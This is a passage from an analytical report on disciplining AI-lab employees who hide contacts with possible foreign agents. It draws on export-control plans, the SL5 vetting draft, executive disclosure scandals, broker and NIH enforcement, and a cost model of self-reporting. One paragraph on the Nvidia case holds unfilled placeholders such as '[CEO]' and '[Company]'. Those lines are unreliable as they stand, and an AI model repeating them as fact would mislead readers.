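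| **Embarrassed silence:** she knew the rule but could not face explaining her debts | One tier lower for three months | Interview, written warning and loss of part of her bonus |
| **False certification:** she ticked "no" after Martin had made his offer | None if dismissed; otherwise no access to the weights for at least a year | Usually dismissal; otherwise a final warning and loss of her whole bonus |
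| **Concealment and a transfer of secrets:** she hid Martin and sent him a confidential training plan | All access ends immediately | Dismissal, a report to the FBI and possibly a lawsuit |

Penalizing Nora for an honest oversight would achieve little, because she was trying to comply. The fault may lie with her manager, who should have passed the report on, or with a badly written rule. If several people make the same mistake, the firm should rewrite the rule.

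An employee who knowingly fails to report a contact because she is embarrassed deserves more than retraining. But the firm also needs her to keep talking, since an intelligence officer could exploit whatever she is ashamed of. Moving her to a lower access tier for three months gives the security team time to find out whether Martin, the contact she didn't report, has approached her colleagues or has any hold over her. A warning and a smaller bonus show her that the rule is serious without turning her against the firm.

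A false certification is much worse than silence, because the firm cannot observe most outside contacts and has to rely on what its staff tell it. If Nora lies in reply to a direct question, the firm has little reason to believe her other answers. Dismissal should be the usual penalty but not an automatic one, partly so that the firm can be lenient with someone who corrects a false answer before the firm discovers it. The penalty for lying also needs to be much heavier than the one for silence. If Nora would lose her job for either, then once she has missed the deadline she has no reason to answer the January form truthfully.

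Once she has sent Martin a training plan, her failure to report him is a minor part of the case. The firm should cut off her access before it interviews her, so that she cannot copy anything else or delete evidence. But it may want to delay dismissing her if the FBI asks it to.

The firm should keep a record of these decisions and compare each new case with earlier ones. Managers will be tempted to call a star researcher's lie an oversight. If they do, other staff will conclude that the rule applies only to people the firm can easily replace.

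### Technology control plans under export rules

US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities manage this with technology control plans, written procedures for who may access the technology and under what conditions. Just Security lists what the Commerce Department looks for in a plan: management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. It argues that AI developers should also log what staff ask internal models and what the models produce, because a model can generate controlled information on demand.

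A plan could support a contact-reporting duty. Some arms-export rules already call for screening employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties. A developer could ask staff who query unreleased models similar questions and reduce the access of anyone who answered falsely. But the licensing rules concern foreign persons. If Nora is a US citizen, her access needs no licence, so the firm would be punishing her under its own policy. The firm also cannot use export rules as an excuse to prefer citizens, and the Justice Department has penalised employers for doing so.

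If an employee loses access under one firm's plan, that restriction does not apply at their next employer. An export licence for a foreign employee covers a single person, and a new employer would have to apply for its own. The government can bar people who break export law from export dealings and publish their names, but failing to report a contact to an employer does not break export law.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to remove access on a much larger scale. On 12 June it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The foreign employees had done nothing wrong, so the episode offers little guidance on disciplining someone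 like Nora. Technology control plans are routine in other industries, but no AI developer is publicly known to have adopted one that penalises staff for hiding contacts.

### Vetting help under Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, told defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop security partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days (by 3 October). The partnerships may include help with vetting, shared threat intelligence and joint exercises in which teams attack AI systems to find weaknesses.

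An agency could advise the firm to lower Nora's access, but the memorandum gives the agency no power to penalise her, and the firm would still make the decision. The memorandum also gives Nora no right that she could enforce if the advice were wrong.

If she applied to another company in the programme, the same agency might informally give it the same advice, though the memorandum doesn't require that. A company outside the programme would hear nothing.

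No agency is publicly known to have begun vetting AI developers' staff under the memorandum. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a public role in testing models, but that programme is voluntary and its deputy director did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed a separate White House accord on AI safety. The accord is also voluntary and provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight of models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its four layers of controls do not include penalties for staff who hide contacts.

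### Graduated vetting in the SL5 standard

The most detailed public proposal for access tiers comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers' security staff. Security Level 5 (SL5) means protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states' top-priority operations. The March 2026 draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custody of the model weights at level 5.

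Staff at every level would complete a disclosure form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire. The firm would screen them again every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, or sooner if monitoring raised a concern. Starting at level 3, staff would have to report foreign contacts and would face limits on second jobs. Starting at level 4, they would also have to give notice of travel. At level 5, the draft adds restrictions that continue after the job ends, although California law would prevent a firm from using them to stop Nora from joining a competitor.

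Under the draft, a demotion would also have practical consequences. Only people at level 5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. If Nora were demoted to level 4, a level 5 colleague would have to accompany her in those areas and the firm would log what she did. She might be able to keep some of her work, but each visit would take up a colleague's time.

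The draft calls for suspending access when signs of risk emerge, but it leaves the detailed vetting and decision rules to a separate framework document. It sets no penalty for an unreported contact. Because a sensitivity level belongs to the position, employees do not keep it when they move to a new employer.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that firms may need the government's help. A later version of the screening rule, in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, lets developers either enter a formal government partnership or run their own system of sensitivity levels. *Personnel Screening* describes vetting at the highest levels as an active area of research. According to MATS, an AI-safety research programme, the SL5 team is building mock data centres in coordination with AI developers and aims to show how they could reach this level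 of security by 2028. No developer is publicly known to have implemented the full personnel system.

### Government clearances for some staff

If work with the weights required a clearance, Nora would risk losing it, a penalty that would follow her to other cleared jobs and that her firm could not waive. The firm could not create this penalty alone, because the government has to agree that a person needs access to classified information before granting a clearance. Normally only US citizens qualify, so requiring clearances for everyone who works with model weights would shut out many of the foreign researchers American developers depend on.

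The government may require clearances for a narrower group. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a December Reuters report that the NSA is considering requiring them for AI work on cryptography. The agency might also ask to see the findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. This was still a proposal in early December, and it would not cover someone like Nora, who doesn't work on cryptography.

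A mandatory clearance would also strengthen the firm's legal position. Federal discrimination law makes an exception when an employee fails to meet a security requirement that the government has imposed on the job under a statute or executive order. That exception does not cover tiers a firm creates itself. But even revoking Nora's clearance would keep her from a rival's model weights only if her job there required a clearance too.

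## How employers have punished undisclosed relationships and interests

No AI developer is publicly known to have dismissed or demoted anyone for hiding contact with an outsider like Martin. Other employers have enforced disclosure duties. The most famous cases involve chief executives who hid relationships, but stockbrokers who hid second jobs and medical researchers who hid Chinese grants were in positions closer to Nora's.

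### McDonald's pays first and investigates later

McDonald's barred managers from sexual or romantic relationships with their direct or indirect reports. In October 2019 the company learned that Steve Easterbrook, its chief executive, had exchanged intimate messages and videos with an employee. He told the company's investigators that he had had no other such relationships. They searched his phone and found nothing to contradict him. The board dismissed him on 1 November.

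The board chose to dismiss Easterbrook without cause. He received about six months' salary and kept share awards worth tens of millions of dollars, which he would have lost if the board had found cause.

In July 2020 an employee told McDonald's that Steve Easterbrook, its former chief executive, had had a sexual relationship with another member of staff. The company searched its email servers, which still held emails he had deleted from his phone. According to the lawsuit it filed in Delaware that August, it found explicit photographs of three employees that he had sent from his work account to his personal one. McDonald's alleged that he had had sexual relationships with all three in the year before he left, and had approved a share grant worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to one of them.

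Easterbrook argued that McDonald's could have found the emails before agreeing his exit terms because it owned the servers. The judge let the case proceed. In December 2021, Easterbrook settled, apologised and returned cash and shares worth more than $105 million.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised him as well. Its January 2023 order found that he had misled investors by hiding the other relationships from the company's investigators. He paid a $400,000 penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, and accepted a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC also faulted McDonald's for not telling investors that it had used its discretion to treat the dismissal as without cause. It did not fine the company, which had cooperated.

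McDonald's made the mistake of agreeing on severance pay before searching its own records. An AI developer could make the same mistake with Nora if it offered her severance pay on the afternoon of her interview.

### BP and a false assurance

At BP, staff had to disclose a relationship with a colleague only if they thought it might create a conflict of interest. In May 2022 the board received an anonymous allegation about the chief executive, Bernard Looney. He disclosed a small number of relationships he had had with colleagues before becoming chief executive. The board, with help from outside lawyers, found no breach of the company's code. In July 2022 he gave the board the assurances it had asked for about his past relationships and future behaviour.

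BP received more allegations in September 2023. Looney accepted that he had not been fully transparent and resigned. In December the board concluded that he had knowingly misled it in July 2022. It called this serious misconduct and dismissed him with immediate effect during his notice period. BP estimated that he would lose up to £32.4 million in pay and shares, mostly unvested share awards. Looney said he was disappointed with how the company had handled the matter. He has since become chairman of an American data-centre developer.

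BP had already reviewed the relationships Bernard Looney disclosed and let him keep his job. He lost the £32.4 million because he had assured BP that there was nothing more to disclose. Nora gave the same kind of assurance when she answered "no" on the January form, although she was answering a narrower question.

In June 2024 BP changed its rules to require staff to disclose any intimate relationship with a colleague, whether or not they see a conflict. The company gave about 4,500 senior managers three months to declare any such relationship from the previous three years. An AI developer could set a similar deadline for declarations when it introduces a contact-reporting duty.

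### Kohl's and Nestlé

Ashley Buchanan was chief executive of Kohl's, an American department-store chain, from January 2025 until the end of April. The company's code of ethics required him to disclose personal relationships that created a conflict of interest. An investigation by outside lawyers found that he had a personal relationship with the founder of a supplier and had told Kohl's to do business with it on "highly unusual terms" that favoured the supplier. He had also caused Kohl's to sign a multimillion-dollar consulting agreement with a team that included the founder. He did not disclose the relationship in either case.

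Kohl's dismissed him for cause. According to its SEC filing, he forfeited all his share awards and had to repay a proportionate part of a $2.5 million signing bonus.

In the spring of 2025, staff at Nestlé, the Swiss food company, used an internal reporting channel to raise concerns that the chief executive, Laurent Freixe, was in a relationship with a direct subordinate. He denied it, and a first internal inquiry did not substantiate the reports. When the concerns continued, the chairman, Paul Bulcke, and the lead independent director oversaw a second inquiry with outside lawyers, which found an undisclosed romantic relationship that breached the code of conduct. Nestlé dismissed Freixe on 1 September 2025, after nearly 40 years at the company. It said he would receive no exit payment but did not say how much he lost. Bulcke left about six months earlier than planned, after investors criticised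 the company's leadership.

Nestlé's first inquiry cleared a man who turned out to be lying. An AI developer should expect some of its own inquiries to clear people who are lying, especially when the only evidence is what two people say about each other.

### Nvidia and Jensen Huang

Nvidia's case, which is still unresolved, most closely matches the concern behind a contact-reporting duty of these cases because it involves a suspected foreign intelligence operation.

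Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, in 1993 and has led it since. Alice Huang, who is not related to him, is a Chinese businesswoman and former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. According to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO says he was not ‘in love’ with Alice Huang* (2026), Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he met her in 2023 and that they began a sexual relationship in the second half of 2024, which ended earlier in 2026.

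Some US officials suspect that China's Ministry of State Security recruited her. China has denied this, and Reuters has been unable to reach her. President Trump told reporters he did not know whether she was a spy. No public evidence establishes that Jensen Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence, according to Newsweek's *Nvidia Scandal Shows Why No CEO Is Above Company Rules*.

Nvidia's *Our Code* applies to every employee and director. It lists personal relationships among the possible sources of conflicts of interest, and tells anyone in a situation that could look like a conflict to contact the company's employment lawyers. People with a conflict must withdraw from decisions on the matter. Penalties range from extra training to dismissal. The passage on conflicts does not mention foreign contacts.

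Nvidia's senior staff apparently learned of the affair from the press. In October a company spokesman told *The New York Times* that Huang's dealings with her were "not unusual or unexpected". When a senator asked Huang why he had not corrected this, he said he had not told the spokesman about the sexual relationship. *The New York Times* reported the intelligence suspicions on 29 October, and news of the affair followed on 6 November. The Information's *Sex, Lies and AI Chips* says that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then went to Huang's home to ask whether a report about the affair was true.

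AsiaOne's *Ex-Nvidia CEO misled top lawyer on affair with Chinese businesswoman, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people and internal correspondence as saying that the CEO had misled Teter, the marketing chief and other leaders about the relationship. This was especially awkward for Teter, who had telephoned the US Commerce Department to ask about Alice Huang's detention in Singapore in the late summer of 2025. She had called Jensen Huang for help, and he had discussed it with Teter.

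On 8 November, Huang told staff in *A Message to Our Company* (2026) that he had been unfaithful to his wife and would cooperate with an investigation. Nvidia (2026) announced the same day that independent directors would oversee the investigation. The board said it had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. Nvidia said the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, two days later.

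Further reports of affairs followed, including one with an executive who reported to [CEO]. CBS News' *[article title]* says the board had been preparing to remove him when he resigned. [Company] announced the resignation on 12 November in a notice that gave no reason and thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions".

On 17 November the new board chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that Huang had resigned voluntarily after disclosing "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct", and that the board did not intend to bring him back, according to Newsweek's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*.

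Six days later Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as chief executive and director. In the company's announcement, the board said that after a series of meetings with Huang it was satisfied with his candour and ability to lead, that his return was in the interests of shareholders, staff and customers, and that input from senior US officials had made it confident he posed no national security risk. Trump, who had publicly called for Huang's return, cited the attorney general's assurance that there was no evidence Huang had broken the law, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

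The board acted before its own investigators had finished their work, which continues. Huang and the company also face inquiries by the FBI, the Justice Department and the SEC, among others. Nvidia has announced no financial penalty for him.

### Did Huang break a duty to disclose?

Nobody has publicly found that he did. Jones said Huang's behaviour was inconsistent with the code but did not say which part. Huang told staff on 24 November that he had violated some of it, according to one person cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang said he violated code of conduct, source says* (2026). He could have meant his relationships with employees rather than anything to do with Alice Huang.

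The code gives fairly strong grounds for thinking that Huang should have told the employment lawyers about her. She was an executive at Megaspeed, a large customer. After leaving, she spoke to Nvidia executives about her plans and was interested in a job at Nvidia. Huang testified that the relationship was over by then and that he had simply passed on her ideas. But the code covers even the appearance of a conflict, and a chief executive's affair with an executive at a major customer is hard to see as anything else.

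He also told the senators that lawyers had advised him he did not have to list her on a government form tied to a security clearance. Advice about that form does not determine what he had to disclose to Nvidia.

A contact-reporting duty might not have caught the relationship either. The sample clause that would require Nora to report Martin's offer covers repeated contact with someone the employee knows or suspects is acting for a foreign government. Huang told the senators that her purchases raised no red flags for him, and nothing public suggests that she asked him for secrets. A rule requiring staff to report intimate relationships with customers and suppliers would have covered her from the second half of 2024, without anyone having to decide whether she was a spy.

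### Nvidia's new compliance posts

Nvidia responded to the affair on 17 November by creating a board committee on national security and export controls, with three directors, which will meet at least quarterly. Nvidia said that day that its existing national security and trade-compliance teams would report to the committee as well as to the chief executive.

When Nvidia reinstated Huang, it also began looking for its first chief compliance officer, who was to report to the board's governance committee. A week later, it decided that the officer would instead report to Huang and the board, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). Anyone in that post would find it difficult to investigate Huang, or to reassure an employee who wanted to report him. Jones has been a director since 1993, and some observers already doubted that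 the board could investigate its chief executive independently, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's clubby board faces a sticky 'honey pot' test* (2026).

An AI developer writing a contact-reporting duty should decide in advance who receives reports about its chief executive. An independent director is the obvious choice.

### Stockbrokers with second jobs

Brokers are much more like ordinary staff, and their industry has for decades punished them for undisclosed outside work. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the SEC, regulates more than 600,000 of them.

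FINRA's Rule 3270, which dates from 2010, requires a broker to give her firm written notice before she does paid work for anyone else. The firm must then consider whether the work would interfere with her duties or mislead customers, and it can forbid the work or set conditions. A separate rule covers private securities deals. In 2025 FINRA proposed to merge the two into a new Rule 3290, which would still require advance notice but would exclude most work unrelated to investment, such as driving a taxi at weekends.

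If Nora were a broker, Rule 3270 would require her to tell her firm about Martin's offer before she agreed to write the paper, but not on the night he made the offer. The rule applies once she works for someone else or can reasonably expect payment. A counterintelligence team would want earlier reporting, but the rule is easy to understand.

Hidden work is often discovered when a customer complains or the firm reviews a broker's emails. A settlement over simple non-disclosure commonly combines a modest fine of $5,000 or $10,000 with a suspension of one to several months. FINRA's sanction guidelines have long recommended a suspension of up to 30 business days when there are no aggravating factors, up to a year when there are, and a longer suspension or a permanent ban in the worst cases. They list misleading the employer as one such factor. Many brokers in these cases had also answered "no"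 to a question about outside work on the firm's yearly compliance form.

For many brokers, the public register matters more than the fine. When a broker leaves a firm, it has 30 days to file a Form U5 giving the reason. A firm that hires her must review her most recent Form U5. If her old firm dismissed her over an alleged breach of investment rules or industry standards, the dismissal also appears on BrokerCheck, a free public website for looking up brokers. BrokerCheck generally keeps her record for ten years after she leaves the industry, and some disciplinary findings stay on it permanently.

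AI developers would find it hard to build a similar register. FINRA can run one because nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to it. The law also protects firms that file honestly, and New York goes further. Its highest court held in 2007 that a broker cannot sue her old firm for defamation over what it writes on the form, even if the firm acted maliciously. This encourages firms to be frank, but it also leaves a broker with a false entry facing a long fight to remove it.

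### Medical researchers with foreign grants

In August 2018 Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote to about 10,000 institutions to warn them of foreign interference. NIH is the US government's main funder of medical research, and universities that apply for its grants must disclose their researchers' other support, including foreign grants and posts. NIH began comparing those disclosures with published papers, in which scientists name their funders and employers. It also received information from the FBI.

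NIH wrote to the universities rather than the scientists because the universities hold the grants. NIH could not dismiss anyone, but it could stop the money, and it told some universities that it no longer wanted particular scientists on its grants.

*Science* magazine reported that by June 2020 NIH had investigated 189 scientists at 87 institutions, and 54 had resigned or lost their jobs. The figures came from a presentation by Michael Lauer, the official in charge. About 70 per cent of those investigated had failed to disclose a foreign grant, and 54 per cent had failed to disclose taking part in a foreign talent programme, which pays scientists abroad to do research for the sponsoring country or move there. In March 2023 *Science* reported that NIH's letters had named 246 scientists, of whom 103, or 42 per cent, had lost their jobs. Most of the 103 had tenure, which normally protects academics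 from dismissal without good cause. More than a fifth of the 246 also lost the right to apply for NIH grants, for up to four years. Universities found nothing to support NIH's concerns in only 14 cases.

Universities responded differently to similar letters, and sometimes one university treated its own staff differently. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston received letters about five scientists. In 2019 it moved to dismiss three, two of whom resigned first, and decided that a fourth did not deserve dismissal. The fifth case was still open. At the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, the chief executive, the centre director and four researchers resigned in December 2019 after an internal review of undisclosed ties to Chinese talent programmes.

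The institutions had their own money at risk. The Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan paid $5.5 million in 2019 to settle government claims that it had failed to disclose two of its researchers' Chinese grants. The Cleveland Clinic dismissed a researcher in 2020, when prosecutors charged him with fraud. They dropped the charges a year later, but the clinic paid $7.6 million in 2024 over his undisclosed foreign support. Neither institution admitted liability.

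About 81 per cent of the scientists named in NIH's letters identified as Asian, and 91 per cent of the collaborations at issue were with China, according to *Science*. NIH said it followed the evidence about undisclosed support. Critics replied that it had looked hardest at China, and that many of the scientists had broken rules that universities had explained badly and rarely enforced before 2018. An AI developer that suddenly began enforcing a neglected disclosure rule against its Chinese-born researchers would face the same criticism, and probably a discrimination claim.

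### Concealment or the contact itself?

In most of these cases, the person could have kept at least some of the relationship or outside work by disclosing it in time. The table gives a judgement on each.

| Case | What would probably have followed from prompt disclosure | What the employer or regulator punished |
|---|---|---|
| **McDonald's** | Discipline anyway, since the policy banned the relationships | At first one relationship, then the lie about the others |
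| **BP** | No penalty for the earlier relationships | The false assurance to the board |
| **Kohl's** | Someone else would have handled both contracts | The hidden conflict and the favourable terms |
| **Nestlé** | A new reporting line, or a new job for one of them | An undisclosed relationship with a subordinate |
| **Nvidia** | Huang would have had to stay out of dealings with Megaspeed | No public finding yet |
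| **Brokers** | Permission, often with conditions | Mostly the missing notice |
| **Medical researchers** | Permission for many grants and posts, but not for two funders paying for the same work | Mostly the missing disclosure |

Concealment is also easier to prove than harm. BP only had to show that Looney's answer in July 2022 was untrue, not that his relationships had harmed anyone. NIH did not have to show that a scientist had passed anything to China. Virginia Rulon-Miller, an IBM manager, won her case partly because she had concealed nothing. Her bosses had known about her boyfriend for months.

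But a rule that punishes only concealment would miss cases where the contact itself was harmful. Buchanan's conduct would have been wrong even if he had named his friend on a form before signing the same contracts. If Nora disclosed Martin's offer but accepted it against the firm's instructions, the firm would need a rule about the work as well as one about reporting.

### Does being valuable help?

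Nvidia's shares fell sharply after Huang resigned, and investors and technology founders campaigned for his return, which clearly helped him. When the board reinstated him, the shares rose by about 34 per cent by midday and lifted the whole American market, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. The investment analyst Dan Ives, who had seen no chance of a return a week earlier, told Nolan that the board "had no choice". The shares fell 5.9 per cent the next day as investors turned back to the political and governance risks.

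The board reinstated the chief executive before it had the results of the independent investigation it had requested into what had happened. His supporters would say that the board was correcting a hasty decision after officials told it there was no security risk, and they may be right. Charles Elson, a corporate-governance specialist, warned before the reversal that special treatment for a chief executive suggests to everyone else that the rules depend on rank.

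The other boards were less forgiving in the end. Easterbrook's and Looney's employers treated them leniently at first, but withdrew that leniency when they discovered that both men had lied. Buchanan was dismissed after three and a half months in his job, when he was easy to replace. Nestlé dismissed Freixe even though he had spent most of his working life there.

Keeping the medical researchers could have put a university's other grants in danger, because the funder was the one complaining. That weakened the usual reason to protect a successful scientist, who brings in millions of dollars in grants. A broker with rich clients is in a similar position, because her firm cannot waive a suspension that FINRA imposes. In both industries, someone outside the employer had the power to insist on discipline. At Nvidia, the strongest outside pressure came from investors and the president, who wanted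 Huang back.

The famous cases probably understate how often employers are lenient, because companies announce the dismissal of a chief executive but rarely announce that they found an undisclosed relationship and decided to overlook it.

### From chief executives to engineers

A finding of cause may cost an engineer, as in Tom's case, much less than it cost Easterbrook or Buchanan. Easterbrook returned more than $105 million because McDonald's had paid him on that scale and his severance terms let it reopen the question of cause. Buchanan had to repay a bonus he had negotiated individually. The SEC is also unlikely to get involved, because shareholders seldom need to know why an engineer left.

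The harm is also different. Boards worry about a chief executive's affair with a subordinate because he has power over her pay and career and because it invites lawsuits, whereas a security team worries that Martin may gain power over Nora. Kohl's is a closer match than McDonald's or Nestlé because Buchanan's hidden loyalty to an outsider affected what he did at work, although Nora's relationship with Martin has not yet affected her work.

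The part of these cases most applicable to AI firms is how the employers found out. At McDonald's, BP and Nestlé, a first inquiry missed the truth, and a later report from someone else revealed it. Huang's general counsel learned of his affair from the press. Boards, journalists and large staffs watch chief executives far more closely than anyone watches engineers, yet most of these relationships stayed hidden for a year or more. An engineer could reasonably expect to keep a few unreported dinners hidden for at least as long.

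An engineer is also easier to dismiss. Dismissing her requires no board vote and little or no severance, and it does not move the share price. If Nvidia dismissed an engineer for hiding a relationship, she might point to Huang and call the decision unfair. But if she brought a discrimination claim, a court might well decide that an engineer and a founder are not in comparable positions.

The cases of the brokers and the medical researchers better show how a contact-reporting duty would work for ordinary staff, because their employers enforced disclosure rules against hundreds of people who were neither famous nor irreplaceable. But the brokers' employers acted under a regulator that could ban a broker from the industry, and the researchers' employers under a funder that could stop a laboratory's money, while a private AI developer would have neither.

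## Whether the threat of dismissal produces reports or concealment

A private AI developer can dismiss staff who hide a contact, but it mostly relies on those same staff to report their contacts. Some people expect the threat of dismissal to make employees report, while others expect it to make them hide contacts more carefully.

### The case for a strict penalty

Nora would gain almost nothing by reporting Martin. She would have to explain her debts to a stranger from the security team and might lose a friend, while most of the benefit would go to her employer. If people who stay silent face no consequences, many in her position will delay reporting and some will never report. Medical researchers, for example, often left foreign grants off their forms while universities rarely enforced the disclosure rule.

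A well-known penalty could also help Nora deal with Martin. She could report him without accusing him of anything, by telling him that she would lose her job if she kept his offer to herself. Colleagues who have sat through awkward security interviews may resent a rule that others ignore without penalty. Even if dismissal deterred nobody, it would remove someone who had lied to the security team from a job with access to the weights.

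### The case that it teaches people to hide

The security team cannot see who Nora has dinner with, so it needs her to tell it. She is less likely to do so if reporting could end her career. She may not be sure that Martin's offer counts. If missing the deadline means dismissal, she would be admitting to a firing offense by reporting on the eighth working day. Even a report made on time could start an inquiry that uncovers an older contact she forgot to mention.

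The threat of dismissal may also discourage Nora's colleagues from reporting. A friend who would tell the security team about Martin if Nora faced only a talking-to might keep quiet if Nora could lose her job and her visa.

Staff will also notice what happens to people who report. The contractor's expert who told his security officer that he believed his wife was a spy soon lost his job and spent a year out of work. His colleagues then had a reason to hesitate before making a similar report.

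These arguments are compatible, because one is about the cost of silence and the other is mostly about the cost of speaking up.

### The employee's choice in numbers

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added the option of reporting one's own offence. In their model, an offender who reports pays a known penalty, while one who keeps quiet pays a larger penalty, but only if the authorities happen to investigate.

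The same reasoning applies to an employee with a contact to report. Let R be the expected cost of reporting it, p the chance that the firm discovers her silence, and S what she loses if it does. An employee moved only by cost reports if

R < p × S.

Suppose Martin has just made his offer to Tom, the engineer with the large pay package, and the deadline has not passed. If the firm dismissed Tom for hiding the offer, he would lose about $1.95 million in unvested shares and repaid bonus. Five weeks without a salary would bring his total loss, S, to about $2 million. If he thinks the firm has a 5 per cent chance of finding out, the expected cost of silence is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000.

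Tom's main worry about reporting is that the firm will move him off its most important project. He estimates that the lost bonuses and slower promotion would cost him $200,000. If he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of being moved, R is $60,000 and he reports Martin. If he thinks the chance is 85 per cent, R is $170,000 and he says nothing.

The table shows how his decision changes with the penalty and the chance of discovery.

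| Situation | S | p | Expected cost of silence | If R is $60,000 | If R is $170,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 million | 5% | $100,000 | Reports | Hides |
| A rival would replace his lost shares | $200,000 | 5% | $10,000 | Hides | Hides |
| The penalty doubles | $4 million | 5% | $200,000 | Reports | Reports |
| The penalty doubles and colleagues shield each other | $4 million | 2% | $80,000 | Reports | Hides |

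A rival's job offer weakens the firm's threat of dismissal most. With an offer, Tom would hide his contact with Martin even if he thought the firm would probably leave him on his project after he reported it.

Doubling the penalty strengthens the incentive to report if nothing else changes. But if it also makes colleagues protect each other, and the chance of discovery drops to 2 per cent, the expected loss from staying silent is smaller than it was under the milder rule. An employee whose R was $90,000 would have reported before and would now hide the contact. With these figures, doubling the penalty weakens the incentive whenever it pushes p below 2.5 per cent. In practice, a Californian firm would struggle to double Tom's loss, because it cannot easily take away his vested shares.

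### What the firm should charge for owning up

Kaplow and Shavell showed that an authority can persuade every offender in their model to report without making the offence more attractive. It charges people who report themselves the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty for being caught (p × S), or slightly less. Offenders then expect to pay about as much as before, but the authority no longer has to spend money on finding them.

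They also considered people who can commit offences of differing seriousness. In that case, the best scheme imposes the heaviest possible penalty for a false report and no further penalty on anyone who tells the truth and pays the set charge. The authority should most often check the people who claim to have done nothing. For a yearly certification, this means investigators should spend more time testing the "no" answers than questioning the few people who tick "yes".

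The comparison is limited because Kaplow and Shavell had harmful acts such as pollution in mind. They wanted polluters who confess to pay something so that pollution does not become free. An AI developer does not want to stop Nora from meeting foreigners at conferences, so it has no reason to penalize her for reporting Martin and should make R as small as it can.

Their treatment of mistakes is also relevant to firms considering automatic dismissal. Suppose investigators sometimes wrongly conclude that an honest person has hidden something. If the scheme works perfectly, everyone they punish for a false denial is innocent, because all the guilty people have already confessed. No real firm will get every guilty person to report, but the better its rule works, the larger the share of innocent people among those it accuses of lying.

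### When an honest report can cost the job

As an at-will employer, the firm could dismiss Tom for reporting, though he has so far assumed it never would. It might decide that anyone Martin had chosen to approach was a risk, and after *Foley* Tom would probably have no claim.

Let q be the chance that an honest report leads to dismissal. The cost of reporting then has two parts, q × S and everything else, such as embarrassment or a worse project. Tom reports only if

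other costs < (p − q) × S.

If p is 5 per cent and q is 3 per cent, the right-hand side is 2 per cent of $2 million, or $40,000. Tom reports if his other costs are below that amount. Doubling S raises the limit to $80,000, so a harsher penalty produces more reports.

Now suppose Tom thinks that q is 8 per cent, perhaps because he has heard about a colleague who reported a contact and left a month later. Reporting has an expected cost of $160,000, before any embarrassment, compared with $100,000 for silence. Doubling the penalty raises these figures to $320,000 and $200,000, which gives him a stronger reason to stay silent.

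A heavier penalty helps only if staff believe they are less likely to lose their jobs if they report a contact than if they keep quiet. At-will employment makes this harder because the firm, which can threaten dismissal without anyone's permission, holds the same power over people who report, and staff know it. Staff also probably see a distorted sample of cases, because a security team keeps most reports confidential, including those that end with a short interview and a thank-you, while everyone notices when a colleague is gone.

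### Someone who is already late

Suppose Tom misses the deadline by a month, and the firm's rule is to fire anyone who reports late. Reporting would now cost him $2 million for certain, while keeping quiet still has an expected cost of $100,000. If money is all he cares about, he won't report the contact unless he is sure the firm is about to find out.

Silence remains cheaper than confessing even over several years. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent in each year, it reaches about 23 per cent over five years. Even if the potential loss stayed at $2 million throughout, the expected cost of silence would be about $450,000, less than a quarter of the cost of confessing. The potential loss would probably shrink as his shares vested, unless the firm granted him new ones. After one year, $600,000 of his shares would be largely out of the firm's reach.

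An employee who missed the reporting deadline, perhaps only because he was busy, must either confess or lie at the next certification. He could end up lying every January to protect himself.

The firm can apply a zero-tolerance rule only to people who confess and people it happens to catch. By adopting the rule, it gives up the chance to hear about Martin from people who have missed the deadline. On the figures above, Tom would come forward if the penalty for reporting late were less than $100,000, such as the loss of part of his bonus.

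### How the secret becomes material for blackmail

Martin knows Tom has not reported him, because nobody from the firm has contacted him and Tom still answers his messages. If Martin works for an intelligence service, the unreported contact is useful to him even if nothing improper has happened yet.

Martin does not have to threaten Tom at first. He can say, truthfully, that Tom's employer would fire him for this, and suggest that they keep it between themselves. He might then ask for something small, such as the names of the people on Tom's team. If Tom hesitates, Martin can mention the messages he has kept.

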